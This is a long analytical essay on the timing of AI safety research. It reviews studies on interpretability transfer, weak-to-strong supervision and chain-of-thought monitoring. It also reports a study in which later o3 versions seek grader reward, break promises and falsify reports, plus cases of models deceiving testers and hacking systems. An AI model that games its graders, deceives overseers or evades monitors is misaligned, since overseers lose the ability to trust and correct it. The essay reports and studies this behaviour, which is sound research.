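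Nobody can observe what would have happened if the early researchers had waited. Reward hacking would surely have come to light anyway. Six months after *Concrete Problems*, OpenAI described a boat-racing game in which its agent ignored the race and circled a lagoon, hitting the same targets repeatedly and scoring about 20 per cent more than human players. Preference learning had precursors, and a company with a capable but hard-to-control language model would have had a strong reason to look for something like it. Shlegeris's argument that industry will find the obvious safety methods by itself is fairly strong here. If the early start brought the method forward by two years, the benefit was those two years and whatever people learned from seeing its faults sooner. No company had a commercial reason to work on agent foundations, so most of that work would probably not exist if MIRI had waited.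 Its value still depends on whether anyone finds a use for it.

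## Experiments on whether safety methods transfer to new systems

In 2018 the computer scientist Jon Gauthier compared AI safety researchers with people who tried to make city transport safe in the 1890s. New York then had over a hundred thousand working horses, and their manure threatened public health. A conscientious engineer would have looked for better ways to remove it. Electric trams and cars soon ended that problem but created others, such as exhaust fumes and drunk driving. Gauthier thought nobody in the age of the horse could have foreseen these new problems.

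Gauthier saw two ways for early safety work to fail. Researchers may study a problem that the next kind of AI does not have, or they may study one that persists but find solutions that only suit the old technology. Traffic collisions, for example, persisted after cars replaced horses, but the measures that protected people from runaway horses look nothing like airbags. Gauthier expected developers to abandon most of the basic assumptions of machine learning within decades, including gradient-based learning and the practice of training a system before deploying it. He called this an intuition and could not put a probability on it.

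A conference session discussed Gauthier's argument and reached a more hopeful view. According to *Discussion on the machine learning approach to AI safety*, engineers in the horse age could have invented brakes, stop lights and seat belts, which would all have been useful for cars. Jan Leike, one of the two organisers, added that they could have imagined super-fast horses and planned roads without pedestrians. The engineers might have worried needlessly about the effect of high speed on the human body, but that seemed an acceptable drawback. The organisers rated how much safety work relied on each of Gauthier's assumptions and how likely each was to last. They thought safety work relied strongly on reinforcement learning, and would have been very surprised if general AI did not fit that framework. They also thought that much of the work on designing good objectives did not depend on the architecture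 at all.

Both sides were arguing from an analogy. Researchers can test part of the question directly, by taking a safety method made for one kind of AI and trying it on another. The result affects how much anyone gains by waiting. Christiano's limit on the value of knowing the architecture, 1/p, assumes that a method built for the wrong architecture is worthless. If the method keeps a share t of its value there, after the cost of adapting it, the limit becomes

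speed-up from knowing the architecture ≤ 1 / (p + (1 − p) × t)

With four equally likely architectures, the limit is 4 if nothing transfers. If methods keep a tenth of their value, it falls to 3.1, below the 3.3 needed to make saving worthwhile on Cotton-Barratt's medians. If they keep half, it falls to 1.6.

### From transformers to recurrent networks

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. A transformer keeps a record of every earlier token and uses the whole record to process each new one. This gives it good recall, but the computation required grows with the square of the length of the text. A recurrent network instead keeps a fixed-size summary, called the state, and updates it after each token. It needs far less memory for long texts, but it loses whatever the summary leaves out.

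Older recurrent networks were slow to train because they had to process a text one token at a time. Mamba and RWKV, two newer recurrent networks, use simpler update rules that let developers train them on all parts of a text at once. Mamba is a state-space model, which means its update rule comes from the mathematics of changing systems. The rule depends on the token Mamba has just read, so Mamba can retain some tokens and drop others. By 2024 both designs performed about as well as transformers of the same size, and it seemed possible that developers would switch to them.

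In *Does Transformer Interpretability Transfer to RNNs?*, Paulo, Marshall and Belrose (2024) tried three interpretability methods made for transformers on recurrent neural networks (RNNs). Interpretability is the study of what happens inside a neural network.

The first method is steering. The researchers gave a model multiple-choice questions about a behaviour, such as whether it would agree to changes in the way it speaks. They recorded its average internal activity for answers that showed the behaviour and for answers that did not, then added the difference while the model was running to push it towards or away from the behaviour. They tested seven behaviours, including flattery, refusal and a wish to survive. They had expected recurrent models to be easier to steer because the state holds so much information in a small space, but the effects were mostly somewhat weaker than in transformers.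 Some behaviours, such as flattery, hardly changed in either of the smaller models. RWKV responded less than Llama 2, a transformer of the same size, but more consistently. Changing the state as well as the ordinary activity increased the effect only a little.

The second method, the tuned lens, converts a middle layer's activity into the model's provisional prediction of the next token. These predictions improve steadily from layer to layer in transformers, and they did in Mamba and RWKV too. In Mamba's earliest layers, the lens mostly returned the latest input token, because Mamba uses the same table of numbers to encode input tokens and to predict output tokens.

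The third experiment is the closest to a safety problem. The researchers trained models to answer truthfully when the name Alice appeared in the prompt and to make systematic errors when the name Bob did. They fitted a probe, a simple formula that estimates the true answer from the model's internal activity, using only easy questions with Alice in the prompt. They then applied it to hard questions with Bob in the prompt, where the model's own answers were unreliable. They also tested an alarm for detecting when the model had switched to its Bob behaviour. In the last two rows of the table, 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. Both rows use the same type of probe.

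| | Mamba | Transformer of similar size |
|---|---|---|
| Largest change in the probability of a behaviour through steering | 0.15 | 0.20 |
| Finding the true answer | 0.76 | 0.69 |
| Detecting the switch to Bob | 0.79 | 0.84 |

The averages cover eleven tasks, and the probe's accuracy varied widely among them. In both models, the probe was almost perfect at judging the sentiment of a text and close to chance on two of the arithmetic tasks.

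The methods worked about as well on a new architecture as on the one they were made for, with little or no redesign. This is partly because all these models have a residual stream, a running list of numbers to which each layer adds its result. The three methods mostly read from that list or write to it, and none of them depends on the attention mechanism, which a transformer uses to draw on information from earlier tokens. Paulo and colleagues did not test methods that trace the exact path of a computation through a network, which would probably depend more on the parts that differ and so be less likely to transfer.

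### Models that fill in blanks

Diffusion language models differ from today's leading models in how they learn and how they generate text. Developers hide some tokens in a text at random and train the model to restore them. To generate text, the model starts with a row of blanks and fills them all in at once. It keeps some of those tokens, blanks out the rest and fills in the blanks again, repeating this until it has kept a token in every position. Most of these models still consist of transformer layers.

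In *DLM-Scope*, Wang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) adapted sparse autoencoders to two of these models, Dream-7B and LLaDA-8B. A sparse autoencoder is a small network that describes a model's internal activity as a combination of a few "features" out of thousands. Ideally each feature stands for something people can recognise, such as a topic or a tone. The researchers found that the method was "not plug-and-play". In an ordinary language model, every token read so far is visible. A diffusion model's text also contains blanks, so they had to decide whether to train the autoencoder on activity at the blanks or at the visible tokens. They also had to apply steering again in every round of guessing, because a diffusion model revises its text many times.

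After these changes the method worked, and steering was often more effective than in the comparison models that write from left to right. The researchers scored steering by how far it moved the text towards the intended concept, with a deduction if the text became less fluent. In the deepest layer they tested, Dream scored up to 0.38 and its counterpart, Qwen-2.5-7B, scored −0.02. In one middle layer, Qwen scored slightly higher than Dream, with 0.14 against 0.11. The experiment used 30 rounds of guessing, so some of the advantage may come from steering the model 30 times.

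Replacing a model's activity with the autoencoder's approximation normally makes the model's predictions worse, and researchers judge the autoencoder by how much worse they get. In the early layers of the diffusion models, the replacement sometimes improved the predictions, which would have misled anyone who relied on experience with ordinary models. Researchers will need to recalibrate such measures when the technique changes.

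In both studies, the method for making a tool transferred to new models. Wang and colleagues had to train new autoencoders for each model, and Paulo and colleagues had to fit new probes. Like the deception detector in the earlier example, the trained tools have to be replaced when the model changes, but a team that knows the method can build a replacement without repeating the original research.

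### Models that reason without words

Many current models write out their reasoning before they answer, and safety staff can monitor that text. Some experimental models reason without writing. They feed the list of numbers normally used to choose the next word straight back in as the next input. One of them, Coconut, learns by replacing written steps with these lists in stages. Another, CODI, learns to reason both ways at once and is trained to make its unwritten reasoning match its written reasoning.

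In *Are Latent Reasoning Models Easily Interpretable?*, Dilgren and Wiegreffe (2026) applied a method from transformer research to Coconut, a latent reasoning model. The method lists the tokens that each vector most resembles. One of their examples asks how long a woman spends solving 3 crosswords at 10 minutes each and 8 sudokus at 5 minutes each. The correct steps are 10 × 3 = 30, 5 × 8 = 40 and 30 + 40 = 70. The top tokens for three of Coconut's vectors were 30, 40 and 70, in that order.

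On a set of school arithmetic problems, a search of the models' vectors found a complete correct chain of steps in 65 to 93 per cent of the answers the models got right, depending on the model. It found one in 24 to 36 per cent of wrong answers, and it found chains taken from unrelated problems only 2 to 8 per cent of the time. The search could take the starting numbers from the question. Without that help, the success rate for correct answers fell to between 8 and 17 per cent in three of the four models, because their vectors held mostly the results of steps and few of the numbers that went into them.

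Dilgren and Wiegreffe also developed a way to recover the steps without knowing the right ones in advance. They changed a number in the question and checked whether the matching step changed as it should. When they built Coconut on a model with about a billion parameters instead of 124 million, the share of answers with verified steps fell by up to 49 percentage points. CODI's share changed by no more than 8 points. Both models had learned from written reasoning, and Dilgren and Wiegreffe warn that the same methods may fail on models trained from the start to reason silently.

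On logic puzzles, the models often did no silent reasoning that could be decoded. They nearly always gave the same answer when the researchers removed all the vectors. *The Illusion of Superposition in Latent CoT via Soft Thinking* likewise reports that Coconut reached 96.6 per cent accuracy without the vectors, by taking the answer directly from the question.

In *Observable Patterns Are Not Explanations*, Aswal, Ferraz and colleagues (2026) doubt that readable steps reveal how the model reasons, even when it needs the vectors. They trained a comparison model on Coconut's schedule but gave it fixed placeholder tokens instead of feeding its own vectors back in. It also showed the patterns that earlier researchers had taken as evidence of a search through several possibilities. On arithmetic problems, correct intermediate numbers appeared more often in the comparison model than in CODI, although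 the comparison model solved 26 per cent of the problems and CODI solved 42 per cent.

The vectors do affect some answers. When Aswal and colleagues removed them, Coconut's score on arithmetic dropped from 36 to 8 per cent. But a version of Coconut trained on a partly shuffled schedule improved from 31 to 39 per cent without its vectors. *Unlocking the Black Box of Latent Reasoning* (2026), which covers models of up to 8 billion parameters, reports more encouraging results. It used probes to find meaningful directions in the vectors and improved the models' reasoning by pushing the vectors along them. The two studies do not necessarily conflict, since a vector can influence an answer without containing a readable account of how the model reached it.

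Some people expect silent reasoning to make models easier to understand. The forum post *Latent reasoning models might be a good thing* argues that written reasoning will stop being a reliable guide as models grow, while a vector compresses a whole thought into one place where researchers can look for it. Coconut's score dropped on a larger base model, which counts against this view, but CODI remained stable.

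These experiments also reveal a risk in any test of transfer. Researchers know to repair a tool that produces nonsense on a new kind of model, but if it produces plausible intermediate numbers, they may believe that it still works. To tell whether a tool still worked, Aswal and colleagues had to build comparison models for the new technique, which nobody could have done before the technique existed.

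### A small model as the supervisor

Future systems may be much more capable than today's, even if developers build them in the same way. Methods such as preference learning could then fail, because preference learning needs people who can tell which of two answers is better. Nobody can yet test this directly by having people supervise an AI that outperforms them at everything. In *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023) replaced the human supervisors with a small model.

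The OpenAI team first trained a small model on correct answers to a task. The small model then labelled new examples, with some mistakes, and a much larger model trained on those labels. For comparison, the team also trained the large model on correct answers, which gave an estimate of the best it could do. The measure of success is the performance gap recovered, or PGR:

PGR = (student − supervisor) / (ceiling − supervisor)

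For example, if the small supervisor scores 60 per cent, the large student model trained on its labels scores 75, and the same large model scores 90 when trained on correct answers, the PGR is (75 − 60) / (90 − 60) = 0.5. A student that only copied its supervisor, including its mistakes, would have a PGR of 0. The student can do better because it already learned much about the task in its earlier training, so the labels mainly have to indicate which task to do.

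All the models belonged to the GPT-4 family, and the largest was trained with about ten million times as much computing power as the smallest. Students nearly always outperformed their supervisors, by margins that varied widely across tasks. On 22 standard language tasks, the largest students often recovered more than half the gap. On chess puzzles, they recovered almost none of it with the weakest supervisors, but more than 40 per cent when supervisor and student were close in size. Students did worst at predicting which of two ChatGPT answers people prefer, usually recovering about a tenth of the gap. This task is the closest to how companies train their models, and Burns and colleagues concluded that ordinary preference learning would probably work poorly on superhuman systems.

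They improved some of these figures with simple changes, though no single change worked everywhere. Rewarding the student for confidence in its own answers, even when it disagreed with the labels, raised the typical PGR on language tasks from about 0.25 to nearly 0.8 when the weakest supervisor was paired with the strongest student. Using a chain of models, each supervising a slightly larger one, helped in chess but hardly at all on language tasks.

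Burns and colleagues describe two ways the real problem could be harder than their experiment. Future models will probably be very good at predicting what people say, so a student might learn to reproduce its human supervisors' mistakes. The supervisors in the experiment were small models, which large models have had no such practice at imitating, and larger students copied fewer of their mistakes. The models had also read human writing about many of the test tasks, so the labels only had to draw out knowledge that people had already put into words. A superhuman model might have abilities that no text describes. The researchers wrote that "we do not yet know what future models will look like" and recommended changing the experiment as people learn more, which is a middle course between waiting and assuming that today's technique will last.

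Later studies have found further limits. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization under Distribution Shifts* (2025) tests what happens when the examples that the small model labels differ from the ones it learned on. The student then rarely uses its own abilities as fully as it does when the two sets match. People supervising an advanced AI would also have to judge work unlike anything they had seen before. *The Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025), a mathematical analysis, traces the main limits to the quality of the supervisor and the student's training objective. The supervisor has to be accurate, and its confidence should match its accuracy. If the student trains on the labels for too long, it learns the supervisor's mistakes as well.

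### From small models to a company's own

Most safety researchers outside the leading companies work with small models, because these are cheap and anyone can download them. If their results do not hold for the largest models, they face a version of the problem Gauthier described, even though the technique has not changed.

Wen, Qiu and colleagues report one of the few direct tests in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*. They gave the weak-to-strong problem to a team of AI agents at Anthropic, with a supervisor of half a billion parameters and a student of 4 billion. Two human researchers had already spent a week adjusting earlier methods and reached a performance gap recovered (PGR) of 0.23 on a set of preferences between chat answers. The agents' best method reached 0.97 on the same set.

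Wen and colleagues then tried two of the agents' methods on other tasks, adjusting only the settings. The best method also worked on checking mathematics and computer code. The other worked on mathematics but failed on code, because it relied on the student's untrained guesses, which were much worse for code.

Wen and colleagues also tried one of the agents' better methods, which had a PGR of 0.78 on the small models, on Claude Sonnet 4, using Anthropic's real training system. The improvement was half a point, too small to distinguish from chance. The method requires the model to have clear preferences between two answers before training, and its preferences on Anthropic's data were too weak to correct the labels. Wen and colleagues suspect that they did not draw out these preferences well enough, since they tried only one way of asking. They also note that the agents' ideas tend to exploit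 peculiarities of the models and data the agents worked with.

One failed attempt with one method is weak evidence. The agents had also been searching for a high score on one dataset, which encourages solutions that fit only that dataset, so a method designed by people for general use might transfer better. Still, in the architecture experiments, probes and steering worked after a move from a transformer to a Mamba model of similar size, while this method gained almost nothing when it was moved to a much more capable model of a familiar type. If that pattern holds, safety researchers gain less from learning the next architecture than from working with the strongest models. They can work with those models now if companies let them.

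### Larger changes of technique

The language models in these experiments all learned from text that people wrote, by predicting the next token or filling in a missing one. In the steering experiments, Mamba and the transformer of similar size were trained on the same collection of text. Two networks that learn from the same text may represent the same things in similar ways, even if their architectures differ. The success of the probes may therefore be due as much to the shared text as to any general property of neural networks, and the experiments cannot separate the two explanations.

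The experiments also used only models with no incentive to hide their knowledge from a probe. Those that answered falsely did so because researchers had trained them to react to a name. A more capable system that knew about the probe might behave differently, whatever its architecture.

Burns and colleagues came closest to testing knowledge that a model did not get from human descriptions. They used AlexNet, an image-recognition network from 2012, to supervise a far better vision model that had learned from pictures without labels. After this training, the vision model did significantly better than AlexNet, which suggests that weak supervision can draw out such knowledge. But people can easily name the object in a photograph, so the experiment doesn't show what would happen with abilities that people lack.

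Researchers could run a harder test without waiting for the next technique. Some game-playing programs have learned entirely by playing against themselves, with no human text or games to imitate. If methods developed for language models also revealed what those programs were planning, Gauthier's worry would be less convincing. A failure would be harder to interpret, because future AI may resemble a game-playing program even less than it resembles a language model.

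## What was learned only from current systems, and how companies timed their response

Probes and steering worked on unfamiliar architectures because they require little from a model beyond internal activity to read. Another safety method, monitoring a model's visible reasoning (also called chain of thought), depends heavily on how companies happen to build their models. Since late 2024, the leading models have written out their reasoning, mostly in ordinary language, before they answer. A monitor, usually a second AI system, can read this reasoning and flag signs that the model intends to do something harmful. Nobody could have developed this method in 2014, and researchers at the companies that use it already expect it to work less well on future models.

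### How written reasoning can reveal intentions

In *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (July 2025), Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and about a dozen other organisations, drew attention to the method as a new but fragile opportunity. They thought a model's plans might show up in its reasoning because it has to write them down to carry them out, or because it tends to write them down even when it doesn't need to.

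A transformer has to write out long reasoning because information passes upwards through a fixed number of layers while the model works on one token. A result from a late layer can get back to an early one only if the model writes a token and then reads it, so the text serves as working memory. For example, a model with 100 layers can take roughly 100 steps in a row before it has to write something, so a plan with 1,000 successive steps must pass through the text at least nine times. Korbak and colleagues think that many of the most severe harms, especially those that require planning ahead, probably need such long reasoning.

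The reasoning that models write out usually makes sense to people because models learn from human writing and mostly keep using words in their usual senses, though nothing in the transformer guarantees this. The reasoning is also fairly candid, because developers train these models largely by rewarding correct final answers, whatever reasoning led to them. Training therefore puts less pressure on the reasoning to look respectable than it puts on the answer.

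Models have written "Let's hack" before exploiting a flaw in their reward, or explained that they were transferring money because a website had told them to. *Monitoring Monitorability*, a later study, found that monitors that read a model's reasoning do better than those that see only its actions. The leading models were generally, but not perfectly, monitorable, and longer reasoning was typically easier to monitor. Reasoning with nothing suspicious in it is weaker evidence. Korbak and colleagues warn that if a task is easy enough for the model to do without writing, harmful reasoning may not appear in the text.

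### How long the method may last

Korbak and colleagues listed several decisions by developers that could make reasoning less readable. More training based only on final answers could make the text less like ordinary English. Rewarding the reasoning itself, such as for being short or inoffensive, could make it a less faithful record of how the model reached its answer. Developers could also adopt architectures that reason internally, like the experimental models that pass lists of numbers back to themselves.

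Sixteen months later, OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) examined how such decisions affect two indirect measures of monitorability: how well a model solves problems without writing any reasoning, and how much it can control what its written reasoning contains. Better pretraining and some architecture changes made models better at reasoning without writing, while reinforcement learning and training on text from other models could give them more control over their written reasoning. OpenAI's researchers called both measures imperfect but concluded that together they indicate models will become harder to monitor through their written reasoning as they become more intelligent.

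The finding about pretraining is the most awkward for developers. Pretraining teaches a model to predict text, and developers measure its success by perplexity. A perplexity of 10 means that the model is on average as unsure of the next token as if it were choosing among ten equally likely ones. Developers try to lower perplexity, but *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability* (draganover, 2026) collects evidence that lower perplexity consistently comes with a greater ability to work without visible reasoning. Chain-of-thought monitoring can therefore weaken just because companies build better models, even if they make no mistakes and cut no corners.

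Architecture can add to the effect. According to press reports that draganover cites, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra is a looped transformer, which runs information through the same layers several times before writing each token. If the 100-layer model in the illustration looped four times, it could take 400 steps between tokens, and the 1,000-step plan would have to pass through the text only twice.

Even the findings about visible reasoning have changed quickly. In March 2026 OpenAI reported that models had surprisingly little control over their written reasoning, and that further training after pretraining reduced it. In November it found that reinforcement learning can increase this control. The two studies may have used different models and kinds of training, so one does not refute the other, but a team that had relied on the March result would have had to reconsider its plans eight months later.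 Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute found in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (2026) that many of the properties that make models monitorable are weakening, some faster than the researchers had expected.

Knowledge of a technique can therefore go out of date. Pachocki (2026), OpenAI's chief scientist, says in *An Alien Mind* that the company first became confident that it could scale up reasoning models in mid-2023. Outsiders first saw such a model in September 2024. People had known since about 2021 that a language model answers better when asked to think aloud, but Korbak and colleagues trust that earlier kind of reasoning less, because developers had trained everything the model wrote to look helpful and harmless. If an outside team had waited for the first reasoning model and then spent three years on a safety method for it, as the hypothetical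 team did with its deception detector, it would finish in September 2027, almost a year after OpenAI warned that the reasoning would become harder to monitor.

Researchers may come to understand visible reasoning well just as it becomes less useful, whereas people who argue for waiting usually assume that knowledge builds up from year to year. If a property of models lasts five years and a method that exploits it takes two years to develop, a team that starts at once gets three years of use, and a team that starts two years later gets one. A method that lost half its value in three years would lose about 21 per cent a year, compared with Cook and Corlouer's default rate of 3 per cent for safety research as a whole.

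Researchers may be able to keep models' reasoning readable for longer. *Monitorability Is Trainable* (2026) reports that training a model to keep its reasoning informative made it easier to monitor, even when its reasoning had already become less useful. It is unclear whether the gains survive further training, particularly as models get better at working without writing out their reasoning. Korbak and colleagues recommended that developers weigh readability when they choose an architecture, and consider going back to an earlier version of a model if its reasoning becomes harder to follow during training. Companies make these choices while designing or training a model, so people who start work on the problem afterwards cannot influence them.

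Some researchers have tried to plan for the possibility that visible reasoning disappears. *A Concrete Roadmap towards Safety Cases based on Chain-of-Thought Monitoring* (2025) sets out what a safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe enough to use, would need if it relied on monitoring a model's visible reasoning. The most capable AIs would have to keep resembling language models with readable reasoning, or another model would have to translate their reasoning into text. The researchers set up prediction markets on their own assumptions, so that they and others could see early if one was failing. *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2025) proposes an easily run test that scores how legible a model's reasoning is and how much of what matters it covers. Any capable language model can apply the test. It may stay useful even if models stop reasoning legibly,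 since a low score on a new model would be worth knowing about.

### A model that learns to please its grader

Visible reasoning also helped researchers study a danger that people had foreseen in outline but had never measured in a leading company's training run. *Concrete Problems* had warned about reward hacking in 2016. A model trained by reinforcement learning might also learn a more general habit of working out what the grader rewards and doing that. The grader is the automatic process that scores the model's work in training. A model with this habit behaves exactly like one that shares the developers' intentions, except when the grader rewards something they did not intend.

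In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) at Apollo Research and OpenAI found a way to separate them. The researchers changed what a model believes about its grader and watched whether its behaviour changed too. To change the belief, they wrote thousands of invented documents, such as news articles, style guides and meeting transcripts, and trained the model on them as if they were ordinary text. The documents described only what the grader and other people prefer, never how an AI behaves, so the model had no behaviour to copy. The researchers could not just tell the model in the prompt, because it might not believe them, or might recognise a test and give the answer it thought the testers wanted.

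The early trials failed. The researchers had altered the model's beliefs about one party at a time, and the model assumed that the others wanted the same. A model trained to please OpenAI's leadership, for example, read that European law favoured a certain style of code and concluded that the leadership must favour it as well. The researchers discovered this by reading the model's visible reasoning. They then trained two copies of each model on opposite stories. In one, the grader prefers style X and the developer prefers Y. In the other, the preferences are the other way round. The measure is

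gap = (how often the first copy uses X) − (how often the second copy uses X)

A positive gap means the model leans towards the grader. The researchers checked the method on models they had trained to please the grader, the users or the leadership. It usually identified the party each model had been trained to please, but the model trained to please users still leaned slightly towards the grader in three of four sets of tasks.

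Højmark and colleagues then tested four versions of OpenAI's o3, saved at different stages of one reinforcement learning run that aimed at capability and included no safety training. They created conflicts over harmless matters of style, such as single or double quotation marks, between the grader and users, the company's leadership or, as a control, a fictional European law. They trained 36 copies of each version, 144 in all. Averaged over 14 sets of coding tasks, later versions sided with the grader more than earlier ones. Conflicts that didn't involve the grader showed little change, so training had not simply made the model more responsive to anything it read.

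They repeated the exercise to test honesty. The model has to promise a supervisor not to use a certain editing tool, and then finds that it can't finish its task without the tool. The table shows how often it broke the promise.

| | Believes the grader rewards finishing the task | Believes the grader rewards honesty | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early version of o3 | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late version of o3 | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

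Changing the belief multiplied the odds of a broken promise by about 2 in the early version and about 68 in the late one. In one example, the late version's reasoning included both that the leadership treats any broken commitment as a failure and that the grader would only run the tests. The model then broke its promise. Højmark and colleagues picked that example for its clarity, but the same pattern appeared in a second test, in which the model could falsify a report.

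The late version kept its promise nine times in ten when it predicted that honesty would earn the reward. A company that tested it under those conditions would have concluded it was honest. Højmark and colleagues point out that the usual remedy, more training against the bad behaviour, might only teach such a model what its graders reward in that situation.

The evidence comes from one run of one model family, and most of the tasks were short. The shift in style towards the grader was clear in short programming problems and in the task with the promise, but smaller and less certain in two other sets of coding tasks. Højmark and colleagues do not know why. Results from two models that Redwood Research had trained to cheat on coding tests give some independent support. On one of the style choices, the average gap in the grader's favour rose from 33 percentage points in OpenAI's original gpt-oss-120b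 to 86 in the cheating version. In Kimi K2.5, a Chinese model, it rose only from 2 to 15.

### Why the habit might spread

In December 2026 van der Weij and colleagues, from Apollo Research, OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, offered a mathematical explanation in *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics*. Their framework describes how reinforcement learning makes some traits more common in a model and others rarer. It predicts that, for the same amount of computing power, more varied training favours strategies that work across many tasks, such as seeking reward.

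A simplified example with invented numbers shows why. Suppose a model practises 1,000 times, spread evenly over 10 kinds of task. A trick that works on only one kind can earn a reward at most 100 times, while a general habit of working out what the grader rewards could earn one all 1,000 times. If the same practice is spread over 100 kinds of task, each trick has only 10 chances and the general habit still has 1,000. The habit's advantage grows from tenfold to a hundredfold without any extra training.

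The general habit can spread only if the model tries it now and then to begin with. An earlier toy model, *Physics of RL*, examined how rare it can be at the start. However rare the author made it, enough variety in the training let it dominate by the end. The boundary was roughly a straight line when both quantities were on logarithmic scales, which means

variety needed ≈ c / p^k

where p is the initial probability of reward-seeking reasoning, and c and k are constants. Each tenfold drop in p therefore multiplies the variety needed by the same factor. A developer who makes the habit rarer before reinforcement learning begins gains some protection, but could lose it again by adding more kinds of task.

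The o3 results fit this theory but don't test its main prediction. Højmark and colleagues compared stages of a single run, so they could measure the effect of more training but not of more varied tasks. A proper test needs several runs that differ only in how varied the tasks are.

### Whether either study could have come earlier

The experiment on o3 could not have been done much earlier. It needed a model that knows enough about its own situation to have beliefs about a grader, and a method of changing those beliefs that other researchers did not describe until 2025. The simulated robot that put its hand in front of the camera in 2017 was gaming its reward, but it had no beliefs about a grader that anyone could change by giving it text to read. The experiment also needed versions of o3 that OpenAI had saved during training, which nobody outside the company could otherwise have used. Without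 them, even a well-funded independent team would have had to use less capable models.

By contrast, someone could have developed a similar theory in 2016, since it needs little more than the assumption that training reinforces whatever earned a reward. Højmark and colleagues cite arguments from 2019 to 2023 that a model might learn to satisfy its training process for its own reasons. Theorists at that time could not have said how often a model considers its grader before reinforcement learning begins, or known that companies would train one model on many kinds of task. But they could have had the equations ready, and perhaps asked companies to save intermediate versions of their models for study. On this evidence, Ord's argument holds for the measurement but much less for the theory.

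Højmark and colleagues are also unsure that the measurement will work on future models, which might detect a planted belief and suppress behaviour that would expose them. They needed many attempts to get reliable results, so if the method found nothing in an unfamiliar model, they could not tell whether the model lacked the habit or the documents were poor. They conclude that now is the time to study the problem.

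### Safeguards that Anthropic meant to specify later

AI companies also have to choose whether to write their own safety rules early or wait. In September 2023 Anthropic published the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, which sorted models into AI Safety Levels, loosely based on the biosafety levels of laboratories that handle dangerous germs. The models of the time were at level 2. Anthropic described level 3 and the protections it would require, but left level 4 and above undefined because they were too far from existing systems. It promised to define level 4 by the time its models reached level 3, and to handle later levels the same way. Anthropic waited for the reason Ord gives, since it thought that detailed rules for models nobody had seen would probably not last.

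The policy improved on ordinary postponement by specifying the event that would end the wait. That event came in May 2025, when Anthropic introduced level 3 protections for Claude Opus 4 because it could no longer rule out that the model needed them. By then Anthropic had rewritten the policy around capability thresholds, which are abilities that call for stronger safeguards. The version then in force listed abilities that would require level 4 safeguards but left most of the details of those safeguards to a future update.

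Version 3.0, in February 2026, separated what Anthropic would do by itself from what it thought the whole industry should do. Anthropic dropped its earlier commitment to stop training, whatever its rivals did, if the safeguards for a more capable model were not ready. It set out much of its own safety work in a Frontier Safety Roadmap, a public list of goals with target dates.

One of these goals shows what a company can specify once it has systems to work with. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* records that in February 2026 the company set out to build an internal method for testing the filters that stop people from using its models to make chemical or biological weapons. The method had to find at least as many weaknesses as all the outsiders in Anthropic's bug bounty, which pays people for reporting them. Anthropic had "moderate confidence" that it would succeed by 1 January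 2027, and warned that research progress is hard to predict. It met the goal on 6 October 2026, almost three months early. Nobody could have written the goal in this form in 2023, because its benchmark is a bug bounty for filters that Anthropic built later.

But the goal is much narrower than the promise of 2023. It commits Anthropic to research that the company already thought it could do, whereas the original policy committed it to having safeguards in place before it went further. A company that writes a rule later has better information, but it also has a nearly finished model that it would like to sell and competitors close behind. Byrnes expects the same pressure on safety research near the end. The history of the policy doesn't show whether better information or stronger competition mattered more at Anthropic, since either would be a reason to replace a fixed promise with a flexible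 one.

### Interpretability work with a shorter horizon

Anthropic has also changed the timing of its research. Its interpretability team worked for years towards a complete account of the mechanisms inside neural networks. Lindsey announced in *Interpretability team priorities update* (December 2026) that the team now concentrates on work likely to help AI safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months, and on new ways to describe how models think.

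One of several reasons Lindsey gives is the decline of visible reasoning. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and OpenAI has reported that GPT-6 Astra's reasoning is less monitorable than that of its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. If written reasoning becomes less informative, monitors will have to look directly at a model's internal activity. Models had also begun to misbehave in real use, including by breaking into other people's computer systems, and Anthropic needed to find out why, which it could do only after the incidents had happened.

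The long-term programme had meanwhile proved difficult, but translating a model's internal activity into ordinary text has worked well enough that Anthropic bases some of its working monitors on it. Lindsey's team does not consider these tools reliable enough to be the main defence, however. Google DeepMind's interpretability team had made a similar change a year earlier, which *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda, Engels and colleagues, 2025) described as a move from ambitious attempts to reverse-engineer models to work on problems that stand directly in the way of AI going well.

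Two leading teams moved away from a long programme and towards problems visible in current models. This fits the information advantage, since both now choose their problems by looking at current systems. It does not show that the long programme began too early, because probes, one of the field's older and simpler tools, are among the methods now in use. For example, Højmark and colleagues report that Anthropic used probes to find that Claude Fable 5 internally distinguishes tasks where cheating is easier from tasks where it is harder. A team that had waited until the need arose to learn how to read internal activity would have started without such tools.

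An 18-month limit is also shorter than uncertainty about timelines alone would justify, since on Ord's figures even a five-year project keeps about 80 per cent of its value. The shift makes more sense as a response to current needs and to disappointing progress on the old goal. If AI takes another ten years or more, and fully explaining a model's mechanisms turns out to require many successive steps, someone else will have to do that work or the field will have lost the time.

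### Two delays in the autumn of 2026

Companies can also gain time by holding a model back. Reuters reported in September 2026 that OpenAI had dropped the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra (*OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*). Saachi Jain, OpenAI's safety chief, said the model had fallen short of the company's standards in alignment tests. The Wall Street Journal reported more deception than before and trouble keeping to the tasks people had authorised.

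OpenAI could learn this only by testing the model, so the case supports the view that some safety work has to wait, but it also shows how little time may then remain. Zvi Mowshowitz noted in *AI #195* (2026) that OpenAI released a later model, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November. A month or two is enough to retrain a model and test it again, but probably not to find out why it deceives people if nobody has studied the question beforehand. The work on reward-seeking makes this more pressing, because a model that passes the second round of tests may have become more honest or may have learned what the tests reward, and the two can't be distinguished by the score alone.

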